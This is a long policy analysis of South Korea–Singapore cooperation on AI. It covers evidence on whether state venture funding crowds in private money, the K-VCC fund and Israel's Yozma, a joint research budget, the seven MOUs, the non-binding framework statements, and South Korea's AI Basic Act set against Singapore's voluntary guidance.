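Economists say that public investment "crowds in" private money when it attracts investors who would otherwise have stayed away. It "crowds out" private money when the state takes deals that others would have financed, or bids up prices until other investors lose interest. The ratio of outside money to state money can't show which happened, so researchers have to estimate what investors would have done without the state.

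The best-known international study, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010), covers 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008. About 9% had money from a state-sponsored investor. The study counts a company as successful if it listed on a stock exchange or another company bought it, unless the price was known to be lower than the total invested. By that measure, 18.9% of the companies with some state-sponsored money succeeded, against 15.3% of those with only private money.

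Companies that got less than a third of their venture money from state-sponsored investors did clearly better than privately funded ones. Those that got between one and two thirds did about as well as privately funded companies, and those that got more than two thirds did worse. The exception was companies with only state-sponsored money, which matched the privately funded group. These comparisons account for country, industry, year and the investors' experience.

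Brander and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose simply because state-sponsored investors picked better companies. They used differences in how much state-sponsored money was available in each country and year, which no single startup could influence, and the pattern held. They warned that the method cannot correct for governments choosing to be more active in some markets than in others.

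The study's result favours buying modest stakes in companies alongside private investors. It does not show that the state should supply less than a third of K-VCC's own money. The researchers measured the share of a company's money that came from state-sponsored venture firms, and they counted a private firm as state-sponsored if it received government support. The whole of K-VCC could therefore count as a state-sponsored investor even if the state supplied only $60 million of its $300 million.

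Two other findings are more relevant to K-VCC. The benefit of a minority share appeared only when governments supported private venture firms, for instance through a fund of funds, and not when they owned the venture firm. This is a good argument for KVIC Asia to invest through private managers instead of buying shares in startups itself. The researchers also found that heavy state involvement did harm mainly in years when venture money was plentiful. 2026 looks like such a year, since South Korean venture investment is up by more than half from a year earlier.

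In the version published five years later, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) found that markets with more state-sponsored money also had more venture-funded companies and more venture money per company. They concluded that state money mostly adds to private money. In the 2010 version, companies with mixed funding did better even after allowing for how much each had raised. In 2015 they attributed the better results largely to the extra investment, which would mean that public money helps mainly by making funding rounds bigger.

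Evidence from Canada is less encouraging. Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, found signs that public money crowded out private investors and that state-backed venture capital firms helped startups less effectively. They called this evidence suggestive. Canada also relied heavily on tax credits for venture funds, which work quite differently from KVIC's investments.

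Studies of South Korea mostly look at what happens to startups and venture firms after they receive public money. *한국 모태펀드 투자기업의 고용 및 매출효과분석* (김준일 and 송원근, 2014) combined KVIC's investment records up to 2013 with company accounts. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Companies that received money through the Korea Fund of Funds had a sales gain of about 30% in the year of investment and the three years after it. The method removes fixed differences between the groups, but venture managers look for companies that are about to grow, so part of the gain may reflect which companies they chose. The method also doesn't show whether private money would have had the same effect.

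A study of 105 South Korean venture capital firms from 2010 to 2013, *정부출자금 지원이 개별 벤처캐피탈(VC)의 창업초기단계 투자에 미치는 영향* (이 and 정, 2016), is more relevant to Lim's complaint about risk. In this sample, firms with more state money invested more in early-stage startups, but the effect weakened past a certain point. Firms whose state money came with an early-stage requirement also invested more in these startups than firms whose state money had no such requirement. This is more hopeful than Lim's remarks suggest, since moderate amounts of public money with the right conditions can increase risk-taking.

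Foreign investors will also consider returns. Venture Square reported that funds backed by the Korea Fund of Funds that closed in 2025 had returned an average of 7.5% a year, or 9.3% without less profitable fields such as film. That is respectable for a public programme, but an investor in Singapore can find similar returns in shares that are much easier to sell, so K-VCC will have to offer better prospects or better terms.

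### Israel's Yozma programme

Israel attracted foreign venture investors with a fairly small amount of public money. Its government launched the Yozma Fund in 1993 with $100 million and helped create ten private venture funds of about $20 million each, according to the OECD's *Benchmarking government support for venture capital*. Each fund needed a foreign venture firm as a partner, along with an Israeli investment company or bank and a team of new Israeli venture capitalists. The state took 40% of each fund, so private investors put in only $1.50 for every state dollar.

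Yozma's main attraction for private partners was the option to buy the state's share after five years at a price fixed in advance. The Global Entrepreneurship Network gives that price as the original cost plus 5% to 7% interest. Suppose the state puts $8 million into a $20 million fund, and the fund triples in value to $60 million. The state's share is worth $24 million, but at 6% interest the partners can buy it for $10.7 million. That leaves them with $49.3 million after the purchase, about 4.1 times the $12 million they invested, compared with 3 times without the option.

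If the fund did badly, the partners could choose not to buy out the state, which would then bear its share of the loss. The state accepted those losses and gave up most of its profit from the best funds to give private investors a strong reason to find good companies. Israel separately offered foreign investors guarantees on their investments. The private partners bought out the state in most cases, and by 2000 Israel's venture market was almost entirely private. Foreigners supplied an average of 71% of investment in Israeli high-tech startups from 2015 to 2023.

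Yozma was only one reason foreign investors came to Israel. Many engineers had just arrived from the former Soviet Union, and the technology boom of the 1990s made it easy to sell shares in Israeli companies on American exchanges. It is impossible to know exactly how much Yozma added, because no one can observe what would have happened without it.

South Korea could still learn from the design of Yozma, which brought in foreign venture firms that worked on deals and taught their Israeli partners venture investing. As the ministry has described it, K-VCC would mainly bring in limited partners, who normally do neither. A foreign insurer with a small stake in a sub-fund is unlikely to help a robotics startup find its first customer in Germany. The ministry could ask foreign venture firms to co-manage sub-funds, or offer investors an option to buy out the state's stake, but it has announced neither.

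Israel has since begun to worry about depending too much on foreign investors. It set up a new programme, Yozma 2.0, to encourage its own pension funds and insurers to invest, adding $0.30 of state money for each dollar they commit. In January 2026 the Israel Innovation Authority announced in *Yozma Fund Deploys USD 450M to Strengthen Israeli Venture Capital Funds* (2026) that it had invested about $450 million. CTech reported that $286 million of this came from the institutions, so the state contributed about $164 million. Like South Korea, Israel included other investors' money in the total it announced for its own programme.

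### Why foreign investors might still stay away

The case for K-VCC is strongest if foreigners avoid South Korea because they don't know the market. John Elton, a partner at the American venture firm Greycroft, told Lee Yeon-woo that his firm had not yet invested in a South Korean company but was looking for opportunities. KVIC could guide an investor like that because it knows nearly every venture manager in the country. Public investment can also signal that a market is worth considering. The OECD's *Leveraging venture capital for SMEs* makes this argument for countries where private investors are scarce.

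However, foreign investors don't need K-VCC to invest in South Korean venture funds. In late 2025 KVIC opened the K-Invest Hub, which handles their currency and investment paperwork in one place and lets them pay dollars straight into the funds, according to Chambers. A foreign pension fund that already likes a manager in Seoul could therefore invest directly and avoid a second layer of fees. K-VCC would mostly suit investors who want KVIC to choose for them or prefer to hold their stake through Singapore. If it only attracts foreigners who would otherwise have used the hub, it will meet its target without bringing new money into South Korea.

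President Lee has also appealed to American investors directly. In Silicon Valley in July 2026, he promised to combine the Korea Fund of Funds, pension funds and private capital to help startups grow, according to *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung* (2026). He did not mention K-VCC, though he was speaking to the kind of investors it needs.

More public money could even deter foreign investors. Nam Jae-woo of the Korea Capital Market Institute warned that a surge of state money into a few deep tech companies could push up their valuations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concentration of Investment in a Few Companies May Inflate Valuations*. Foreign investors would then have to pay more for the same shares. K-VCC is too small to raise valuations by itself, but it will invest in the same fields as much larger state programmes.

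K-VCC's hardest problem is how investors get their money out. South Korean venture funds recovered 3.1 trillion won in 2025 but still had about 32 trillion invested in companies, Chambers reports. At that pace, they would need about ten years to recover that money. They depend heavily on stock market listings because large companies buy startups less often than in the United States. Foreign buyers could help, but since July 2025 they have needed government approval for any takeover that involves "national core technologies", in fields such as semiconductors, batteries and biotechnology. That rule is likely to cover some of the deep tech startups K-VCC wants to finance.

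## Joint research, the AI Alliance and the seven agreements

K-VCC will invest in startups in exchange for shares, while South Korea's science ministry plans to award research grants through a joint programme worth 50 billion won over five years from 2027. Universities and companies that collaborate under the AI Alliance or the seven agreements will have to fund the work themselves or apply to a programme like this one.

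### What 50 billion won can pay for

The programme would spend an average of 10 billion won (about $7 million) a year. The ministry requested about 200 times as much, 2.08 trillion won, for all digital technology research in 2027, according to Edaily's *과기정통부, 내년 ICT R&D 23.6% 증액…2조755억 ‘역대 최대’* (2026).

The sum is also small compared with the price of computing. The ministry wants to spend 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation AI chips, as 서 (2026) reports in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. At that average price, a full year's funding for the joint programme would buy 26 chips. Teams will have to choose problems that don't require training a large model from scratch, or get computing time elsewhere.

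Lee wanted the programme to address humanity's grand challenges and promised to help bring its results to the world market. The ministry described the programme's field only as AI and digital technology, but the partnership the two countries agreed in November 2025 gives a better idea of likely topics. It covers AI governance, embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), 6G networks and cybersecurity, according to BABL AI's *Singapore and South Korea Forge Strategic Partnership to Advance AI Safety*.

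The ministry has not explained how it will give priority to Singapore. It could reserve some topics for teams with a Singaporean member, which would guarantee Singapore a share. Or it could open every topic to all countries and give extra marks to teams with a Singaporean partner. Teams with a strong Canadian or German partner could then still win, and Singapore might get very little.

### How two national agencies run a call

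In late 2022, IITP and AISG planned a joint call, which is a public invitation to apply for research money on a stated topic. That December, the two governments signed an MOU on AI. Singapore's government expected the MOU to "pave the way" for joint research, according to MDDI's *Securing AI Collaborations between Singapore and Republic of Korea* (2022).

The draft plan appears in K-ERC's *MSIT to sign AI MoU with MCI of Singapore* (2022), which republishes the South Korean ministry's press release. The agencies chose one topic, AI for managing energy use in buildings. They scheduled joint planning for September to December 2022 and hoped to open the call in February 2023 and start research that July. The budget was 1.6 billion won over two years, half from each country.

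In a joint call, each agency normally pays only the researchers in its own country. Suppose IITP and AISG choose predicting faults in factory robots as a topic. A group at KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, and a group at the National University of Singapore (NUS) write one proposal with two equal budgets: 600 million won a year for KAIST and about S$520,000 a year for NUS. Experts for both agencies review it. If both agencies approve it, IITP pays KAIST and AISG pays NUS. If AISG rejects it, the project usually does not go ahead, even if IITP liked it and had the money.

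The agency with less money therefore limits the size of a joint call. South Korea has announced 50 billion won, but Singapore has not announced a matching sum. If IITP spent the full 50 billion won on joint calls with AISG on the equal terms of 2022, AISG would have to provide about S$8.7 million a year. Singapore's national AI research budget could cover that, but AISG has so far agreed only to plan projects.

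South Korea can also run a call by itself. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *2025년 제5차 디지털혁신기술국제공동연구사업* (2025), which the science minister and the head of IITP published in August 2025, offered money for one project on 5G or 6G networks and one on AI. A South Korean institution had to lead each project and could choose its partner's country. This is quicker because IITP doesn't have to wait for a foreign agency to find money and reviewers. It also gives Singapore less influence over the topics.

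Applicants had 30 days from the notice to the deadline, and the online system accepted proposals only in the last 16. Few teams could find a foreign partner, agree on who does what and write a good proposal in that time. Groups that already know each other have a big advantage, and helping researchers meet before a call opens is probably the most practical use of an MOU between two universities.

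South Korea already funds at least one project with Singapore under the same programme. South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University leads it, working with the company DeepBrain AI, Singapore Management University and the cybersecurity firm Ensign InfoSecurity. They are developing an online service that detects deepfakes (realistic fake videos or voices made with AI), and the project runs until August 2028, according to Venture Square's *딥브레인AI, 과기부 디지털혁신기술국제공동연구개발사업 합류*.

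The partners plan to collect and generate data in both countries, so that the fakes cover different languages, cultures and dialects. They will also develop methods for generating and detecting fakes in tandem, using each new kind of attack to improve detection. A foreign partner is useful because a detector trained mainly on Korean speakers might miss a fake of a Singaporean bank manager who switches between English and Mandarin.

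### Whether the 2027 budget includes the programme

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The science ministry will get 29.7 trillion won, of which about 9.4 trillion is for AI, as 김 (2026) reports in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. Published summaries of the budget do not name the joint programme with Singapore.

The joint programme's absence from 서's breakdown of the budget request is weak evidence that the ministry left it out. The smallest AI item in the breakdown is a 25 billion won scheme for training AI specialists. The joint programme would spend an average of 10 billion won a year, an amount that could easily be missing from a summary of a budget this large.

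Better evidence came on 13 November, when Edaily's *정부, AI 국제공동연구 예산 28% 확대…124억원 투입* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to raise its budget for international joint research in AI and digital technology by 28%, to 12.4 billion won. That implies a 2026 budget of about 9.7 billion won and an increase of about 2.7 billion. Adding a full 10 billion won for a new programme would have roughly doubled this budget.

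The new programme may start small. Grants that begin in July cover only half a year, and a first call usually funds few projects. If the programme got the whole increase of 2.7 billion won in 2027, the ministry would have to spend an average of 11.8 billion won a year over the following four years to reach 50 billion. That is plausible, but later budgets would have to provide almost all of the money.

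It is also possible that the new programme will gradually replace the old one, which already costs almost 10 billion won a year. Much of the 50 billion won would then continue existing spending under a new name. Or the ministry may have put the new programme under a separate heading. The fields listed in November (deepfake detection, AI devices, cybersecurity and medical AI) don't settle the matter, because deepfake detection is already the subject of the Sungkyunkwan project.

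The 12.4 billion won figure also predates the Assembly's vote. The Assembly cut the government's total research budget by about 75 billion won, to 39.4 trillion won, as 정 (2026) reports in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*. That cut is larger than the budget for the whole five-year programme, although nothing suggests that it affected work with Singapore.

IITP and AISG had not published any topics by early December 2026. They are not late by the 2022 timetable, under which a plan finished in December would lead to a call in February 2027 and research from July. IITP presented its new projects to applicants at a briefing in January 2026, according to Digital Today, and a similar event in January 2027 would be a suitable place to announce the topics. If no call has opened by summer 2027, the programme will almost certainly miss its first year.

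### What the AI Alliance has done

Lee announced the AI Alliance on 2 March, but nobody founded it that day. He described it as launched, while the two South Korean ministries promised only to work towards it. The English text of his speech came from an AI translation service, so the tense of one verb is poor evidence that the alliance already existed. NTU and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) later wrote that the two countries had launched it, but neither mentions a founding document or any members.

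The ministries hoped to draw the first members from the summit. About 150 people attended, including entrepreneurs, venture investors and researchers, according to NTU. IITP, AISG, NIPA, KAIST and NUS are obvious candidates, but neither government has named them as founders.

Nine months later, the alliance still has no known secretariat, budget or member list, and no reported meetings. The ministries gave it three tasks: helping AI startups, joint research, and exchanges of people and companies. Other bodies already do all three. NIPA takes startups to Singapore, IITP and AISG plan research, and universities arrange their own exchanges.

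A working alliance could still be useful. For example, a South Korean startup that wanted to test its chest X-ray software in a Singaporean hospital would need a doctor willing to run the test, advice on patient data and perhaps a local company to install the system. A secretariat of three or four people with good contacts could save the startup months of searching. It would cost very little compared with the fund, so the lack of one suggests the alliance is a low priority for both governments.

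Officials have also started to build a separate channel. South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, met a senior official of Singapore's digital ministry in Seoul on 7 July. They discussed AI policy, and the South Korean ministry wants to set up a joint digital consultative body to follow up on the leaders' talks, according to Edaily's *류제명 차관, 싱가포르와 AI·디지털 협력 논의* (2026). Because that body would belong to the two governments, companies and universities would still need the alliance, or something like it, to have a say.

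### The seven agreements

The ministries counted seven MOUs, but Asia Business Daily lists four groups of partners and Digital Today lists five. The total comes to seven if Autonomous A2Z, a South Korean developer of self-driving vehicles, signed a separate MOU with each of its three partners.

| South Korean partner | Singaporean partner | Subject | Other spellings in English reports |
|---|---|---|---|
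| KAIST Graduate School of AI | NUS School of Computing | AI research | |
| Autonomous A2Z | NCS | Self-driving vehicles | |
| Autonomous A2Z | SMRT | Self-driving vehicles | |
| Autonomous A2Z | Tong Tar | Self-driving vehicles | Tongtar |
| Lablup | PTCsys | Computing infrastructure for AI | Rableup, Rablup |
| Lablup | Knovel | AI research and education | Rableup, Rablup; Gnoble |
| NIPA | HTX | AI for public safety | |

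By this inferred count, the reports cover all seven agreements. But if A2Z signed a single MOU with all three partners, two of the seven would still be unidentified.

The odd spellings come from translation. Korean uses one letter for both "l" and "r", so a translator who doesn't know Lablup can easily write "Rableup". Later news is easier to find by searching for the names in the first two columns, because the misspelt ones return almost no results.

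### Self-driving vehicles

A2Z's agreements are with NCS, a technology services company; SMRT, which runs metro lines and public buses; and Tong Tar, which operates private coaches. The two governments had already chosen self-driving transport as a field for joint work in their November 2025 partnership, as BABL AI notes.

The ministries announced only that A2Z would cooperate with the three companies on autonomous driving, but each company's business suggests its role. A2Z would supply the system that reads the cameras and laser sensors, predicts what other road users will do, and steers and brakes. NCS could connect the vehicles to a control centre. SMRT and Tong Tar have depots, mechanics, passengers and staff who know the roads.

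A2Z has to adapt its software before a bus from Seoul can drive itself in Singapore. South Koreans drive on the right and Singaporeans on the left, so in Singapore turns across oncoming traffic are to the right instead of the left. The software also has to recognize different signs and road markings, and handle tropical downpours, which blur cameras and scatter the light from laser sensors. Developers usually start with a detailed map of a single route and have a person drive it many times to collect data. Then they let the system drive, with a safety operator ready to take over.

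Singapore's Land Transport Authority tests self-driving vehicles on a closed circuit before it allows trials on public roads, a process A2Z already knows. In 2025 the ride-hailing company Grab announced a trial of an A2Z shuttle bus for its own staff, on a short route between its Singapore headquarters and a metro station. A2Z was therefore involved in Singapore before Lee's visit, and not all of its future work there will result from the MOUs.

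SMRT is the most valuable partner but may be the slowest. The Land Transport Authority plans Singapore's public bus routes and hires companies to run them, so SMRT can't decide on its own to put A2Z's driverless bus on a public route. Tong Tar has more freedom because it carries passengers under private contracts. A factory owner, for example, could agree to try a self-driving shuttle between the factory gate and the nearest station. The shuttle would still need official approval, but it wouldn't require redesigning a public service.

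In any case, the savings come only after the trial. Suppose Tong Tar runs three shuttles in two shifts and employs six drivers. During a trial, each shuttle needs a safety operator on board, so the company still pays six people and also pays for the self-driving system. If the authority later lets one person supervise all three shuttles from a control room, two people can do the work of six. The business case depends on that permission, which an MOU between companies cannot grant.

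The announcement did not include a route, number of vehicles or start date. As of December 2026, no service is publicly known to have resulted from the three agreements. Nine months is a short time for this work, especially if A2Z has to map a new route and pass new tests, so the lack of news is not yet a bad sign.

### Computing and university research

Lablup, a Seoul company, makes software that lets many people share expensive AI chips. Suppose a company has 16 chips and gives four to each of four teams. When two teams are in meetings, their eight chips sit idle, even if a third team is waiting hours for its four chips to finish a job. Lablup's software treats all 16 as one pool and assigns them to whoever needs them. It can also divide a single chip among several people with small tasks, such as students testing their first programs.

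PTCsys, which supplies computing equipment in Singapore, has an agreement with Lablup covering infrastructure for high-performance computing, in which many processors work on one large problem. The natural deal would be for PTCsys to sell and install machines with Lablup's software on them. That would give Lablup a local sales force and PTCsys a product its competitors lack.

The agreement with Knovel covers AI research and education. Asia Business Daily also mentions AI platforms for industry but doesn't make clear which of Lablup's two partners would work on them. Both agreements look like ordinary commercial partnerships that would have made sense without a state visit. Their results would be sales and training courses, which small private companies often don't announce.

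The agreement between KAIST and NUS links KAIST's graduate school of AI with the NUS School of Computing. University MOUs usually lead to student exchanges, visits and joint papers, but rarely come with much money, so the joint research programme matters more to KAIST and NUS than to the other signatories. Two universities that already have an agreement could apply as soon as IITP and AISG open a call. It would be hard to tell whether any joint papers resulted from the agreement or would have been written anyway.

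### Public safety and NIPA's work in Singapore

The heads of NIPA and HTX signed their agreement in front of Lee and Wong (HTX, 2026), and it also appears on the governments' list. A photo caption in Asia Business Daily places the signing at Singapore's foreign ministry, but Digital Today reported that all seven agreements were signed at the AI summit. The ministries evidently included this agreement from the official ceremony in their total for the summit.

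HTX mentions five other MOUs between the two countries that day, which would make six. Singapore's foreign ministry and Kendall both list five in total, so HTX probably included its own agreement in its count of five.

HTX has published more about its agreement than any other signatory. HTX and NIPA will hold workshops, technical seminars and conferences. NIPA will also encourage South Korean companies to enter programmes at Hatch, HTX's innovation centre, including DimensionX, an international competition for technology with both public safety and commercial uses. HTX says the agencies will "explore" how NIPA's grants and services could help startups take part.

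Such a programme could work well for a small company. For example, a South Korean startup with a drone that finds people in smoke-filled buildings could win a place in DimensionX. NIPA would pay part of the cost of adapting the drone, and Singapore's firefighters would test it in a training building. Even if HTX never bought one, the startup could tell other fire services that professionals had used it. But the word "explore" doesn't commit either agency to paying for anything, and there are no published figures for how many South Korean companies have entered through NIPA.

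NIPA also backs a separate programme for startups, ICT Growth Singapore. At its demo day on 17 September 2026, nine South Korean technology companies pitched their products to possible customers and investors. The audience of 98 came from government, finance, investment and industry, according to a press release reprinted in Thailand Business News' *Nine Korean deep-tech companies showcase technologies in Singapore* (2026). This is the most concrete activity from any of the signatories since March, but the number of pilots and sales a year later would be a much better measure than attendance, which is an easy target to meet.

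Singapore's government seems to want more of these companies. At a NIPA event in Seoul on 27 November, the head of the Singapore Economic Development Board's South Korea office invited AI companies to test their technology in Singapore and expand abroad from there (김, 2026, *싱가포르가 택한 AI 전략은 '활용'…한국 기업에 러브콜*). NIPA and the board can arrange introductions directly, so a startup that wants to try its product in Singapore need not wait for the AI Alliance.

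## What the two governments have agreed, and their rules for AI

On 2 March 2026, the governments of South Korea and Singapore announced that they wanted a framework for AI cooperation. Neither had published a signed framework by early December. A South Korean startup can find customers in Singapore without one, but only the governments can make their rules compatible, so that a company that has tested its product for one country doesn't have to repeat the testing for the other.

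### How each side described the framework

| Whose account | Wording | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's science and SME ministries | "will establish a cooperation framework with Singapore" | Asia Business Daily |
| President Lee's office | "agreed to pursue" an AI Cooperation Framework | Diplomacy Journal |
| Prime Minister Wong | "work towards a bilateral framework for specific areas of AI collaboration" | Wong |
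| Singapore's foreign ministry | "agreed to explore developing frameworks" | Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

The South Korean ministries seem to have meant something different by "framework". In the same announcement they called the AI Alliance a "strategic AI cooperation framework for the public and private sectors", so they probably meant working relationships in general. The other three texts refer to something the governments would draw up together.

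The two South Korean texts are translations, so the difference between "pursue" and "work towards" means little. The ministry itself wrote "explore developing" in English, and diplomats choose such phrases carefully. A government that has agreed to explore developing something can drop the idea without breaking a promise.

On 2 March the leaders had apparently not settled how many documents they wanted or what to put in them. Singapore's foreign ministry wrote of several frameworks, covering AI, digital issues and cybersecurity, while Wong wanted a single framework for specific areas of AI. Lee's office hoped to build on the framework with joint research and investment in AI for industrial machines and everyday life.

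### Who is bound to do what

These statements and most of the documents the two countries have signed create no legal duties. An MOU's wording usually shows that it isn't binding. For example, Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry published an MOU on a regular dialogue about the digital economy that is between "Participants" who "have reached the following understandings". A treaty would normally have "Parties" that "agree".

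Some governments state explicitly that a memorandum is not legally binding. A memorandum that Japan's Digital Agency (2026) published in August "does not and is not intended to create or impose any legal obligation". Governments also like MOUs because they can sign them without a legislative vote. South Korea's constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for treaties that place a heavy financial burden on the state.

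The foreign ministry's list of documents from the visit includes neither the fund nor the AI Alliance, so there is no sign of an intergovernmental agreement on either. The list seems to cover only documents between governments and their agencies, so a deal's absence doesn't mean it is unimportant. The list also omits an investment MOU that Lee publicly welcomed, between the state-owned Korea Development Bank and Seviora, an asset manager owned by Singapore's state investor Temasek.

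South Korea could therefore shrink, delay or cancel K-VCC without breaking an agreement with Singapore. Singapore owes KVIC Asia only the treatment it gives any other licensed fund manager. Enforceable duties will come from contracts. KVIC will owe money to K-VCC once it signs a commitment, and IITP will owe a research team its grant once the two sign an agreement.

A leader's public promise can occasionally bind a country on its own. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. But the court looked for a clear intention to be bound, which is hard to find in a fundraising target from a summit speech.

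### The agreements since 2022

The two countries' strongest agreement on AI is the Digital Partnership Agreement, which is legally binding because it is a trade treaty. It is more than three years older than the alliance. They signed it in November 2022, and it took effect in January 2023, according to *The Korea and Singapore Digital Partnership Agreement enters into force* from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

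The treaty's provisions on AI are soft. The two countries promise to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks for AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Signed Korea-Singapore Digital Partnership Agreement including artificial intelligence regulatory standards*. It would be hard to prove that either government had broken this promise. The rules on moving data across borders are firmer and probably matter more to an AI company.

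| Date | Agreement | What it covers on AI | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Digital Partnership Agreement | Promoting AI governance and ethics frameworks | Yes |
| December 2022 | MOU on AI | Talent, research, good practice and aligned governance | No |
| November 2025 | Strategic Partnership | Exploring work on AI safety, governance and industry | No |
| November 2025 | MOU on digital cooperation | Digital cooperation, possibly with a joint committee | No |
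| November 2025 | MOU on AI safety | Joint work on the science of AI safety | No |
| June 2026 | MOU on personal data | Cooperation between the data protection authorities | No |

The 2022 MOU on AI already covered much of what a new framework might contain. According to MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, the two governments wanted to give Singapore easier access to South Korean AI and talent, turn research into products, share good practice and align their AI governance frameworks. They expected alignment to reduce companies' costs and contribute to international standards.

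Three years later, the two governments were still at an early stage. Their joint statement on the Strategic Partnership, in *Official Visit by Prime Minister and Minister for Finance Lawrence Wong* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), again commits them only to "explore" collaboration on AI safety and governance. Wong said this work would build trust in AI, according to *Singapore and South Korea launch strategic partnership to deepen economic links* (Ng, 2025).

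Under the statement, the two foreign ministries review progress, and a steering committee led by a South Korean vice minister and Singapore's top foreign ministry official meets to discuss the relationship. South Korea's science ministry and its Singaporean counterpart were to consider a joint committee on digital matters "if necessary".

This committee is probably the digital consultative body that officials discussed in Seoul on 7 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum of Understanding on digital cooperation*, the two countries agreed that day to establish it to carry out the digital MOU, but the South Korean ministry said only that it was pursuing the idea. The committee would be the natural place to negotiate an AI framework.

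How much it achieves will depend on how often it meets, and every two years is too seldom to keep up with AI. The two trade ministries held their first Digital Economy Dialogue in May 2023 and the next only in August 2025 (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Korea and Singapore Held 2nd Digital Economy Dialogue*, 2025).

The data protection authorities moved faster, signing their own MOU on 15 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Commission and Personal Information Protection Commission signed memorandum*. That November, Singapore's ambassador in Seoul, Wong Kai Jiun, cited digital trade agreements from 2023 and 2024 as examples of how the relationship had grown (Choi, 2026, *Singapore envoy sees new opportunities in strategic ties with South Korea*).

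Singapore also has an AI cooperation MOU with Australia, and officials from both countries built on it at a dialogue in July 2026, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A similar agreement between South Korea and Singapore would be easy to sign but would add little to their 2022 MOU. A new framework would be more useful if it named specific products and committed regulators to accept each other's test results.

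### Balakrishnan's three proposals

At the AI Connect Summit, Singapore's foreign minister, Balakrishnan, suggested three areas where the two countries could do this kind of work. He described trusted supply chains as running from data to code, deployment and monitoring. He did not give examples or say who would pay.

A bank in Singapore might buy fraud detection software from a company in Seoul that built it on a free model from a third country, trained it on card payments and updates it every month. With a trusted supply chain, the bank would have a reliable record of the model, the data and each update. If researchers found a hidden flaw in the free model, the bank could check within an hour whether it was affected. The two countries already have a Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement, but it has a different purpose, which is to keep supplies stable and resilient.

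In the Strategic Partnership, the two countries agreed to explore common approaches to evaluating medical devices that use AI, which is a good example of interoperable standards. Under a common approach, a company that had tested software for spotting eye disease on 5,000 scans in Seoul could submit the same results in Singapore, perhaps with a smaller test on local patients. The two regulators already have an agreement to recognise each other's checks on how medicines are manufactured.

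Singapore could also take a shared standard to its neighbours. It will chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2027 and wants to align the region's approaches to AI governance, according to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026). A test accepted in all eleven ASEAN countries would be much more useful to a South Korean company than one accepted only in Singapore.

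Balakrishnan used "interoperable systems" to mean products and services that work across borders. 김 reports that HTX has chosen Deeply, a South Korean company whose AI analyses sound, for a trial worth about $100,000. To alert the police to a scream in a car park, software like this has to take audio from the microphones already there and send the time and place in a format the control room's computers can read. Without a common format, engineers have to rebuild that connection for every customer.

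NIPA plans to help with such costs through a new scheme that will pay for trials when a Singaporean agency or a large technology contractor wants to test a South Korean product. It expects to invite applications in March 2027. The scheme is a small practical step towards Balakrishnan's third proposal and doesn't need an agreement between the governments.

### South Korea's law and Singapore's guidance

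South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the industry and places duties on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. These companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label realistic fake images, sound and video. Developers of models trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing power have extra safety duties.

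The strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as healthcare, energy, lending and hiring. Providers need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results, human oversight and records of what they have done. The law also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the South Korean market or users there.

The penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or a little over $20,000, and the science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A company that doesn't tell users about its AI can be fined directly, but one without a risk plan can generally be fined only if it ignores an official order to correct the problem.

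Singapore has no general AI law. Its government published a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and added versions for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026. All three are voluntary. Companies can also use AI Verify, a government-backed set of tests, to check a system and show customers the results.

Singapore's AI guidance is voluntary, but its ordinary laws still apply to AI companies. A company that misuses personal data can be fined up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. That is far more than the maximum fine under South Korea's AI law.

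Singapore can rewrite its guidance within months when the technology changes, as it did for AI agents, but a careless company can ignore the guidance. South Korea's law gives customers and courts something firmer to rely on, though startups there have complained that they can't tell whether the high-impact rules cover them.

### A hiring tool in both countries

A company in Seoul sells software that reads job applications, scores recorded interviews and ranks the candidates. It has one customer in South Korea, a chain of shops, and wants to sell to a hotel group in Singapore.

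In South Korea, the company must first decide whether its tool is high-impact. Hiring is on the law's list of high-impact uses, but the science ministry also considers how involved a person is in the final decision. A tool that rejects candidates automatically is much more likely to qualify than one that helps a manager decide whom to interview. If the company is unsure, it can ask the ministry for a ruling.

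The shops have fewer duties under the AI law, because an employer that only uses a tool to hire its own staff is likely to count as a user. They still have to obey South Korea's data protection law. If software alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation or a human review, and in some cases refuse the decision.

In Singapore the company doesn't need to classify its tool, and most of the legal responsibility falls on the hotel group. A new Workplace Fairness Act, which the government plans to bring into force by the end of 2027, will prohibit employers from rejecting people because of characteristics such as age, race, religion or disability, even when they use software to make the decision.

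| Question | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an AI law for the tool? | Yes, with strict duties if it is high-impact | No, only voluntary guidance |
| Who has most of the duties? | The company that sells it | The employer that uses it |
| Can a rejected applicant demand an explanation? | Yes, if the decision was fully automated | No general right |
| Does the seller have to keep safety records? | Yes, if the tool is high-impact | No, but customers may ask for them |

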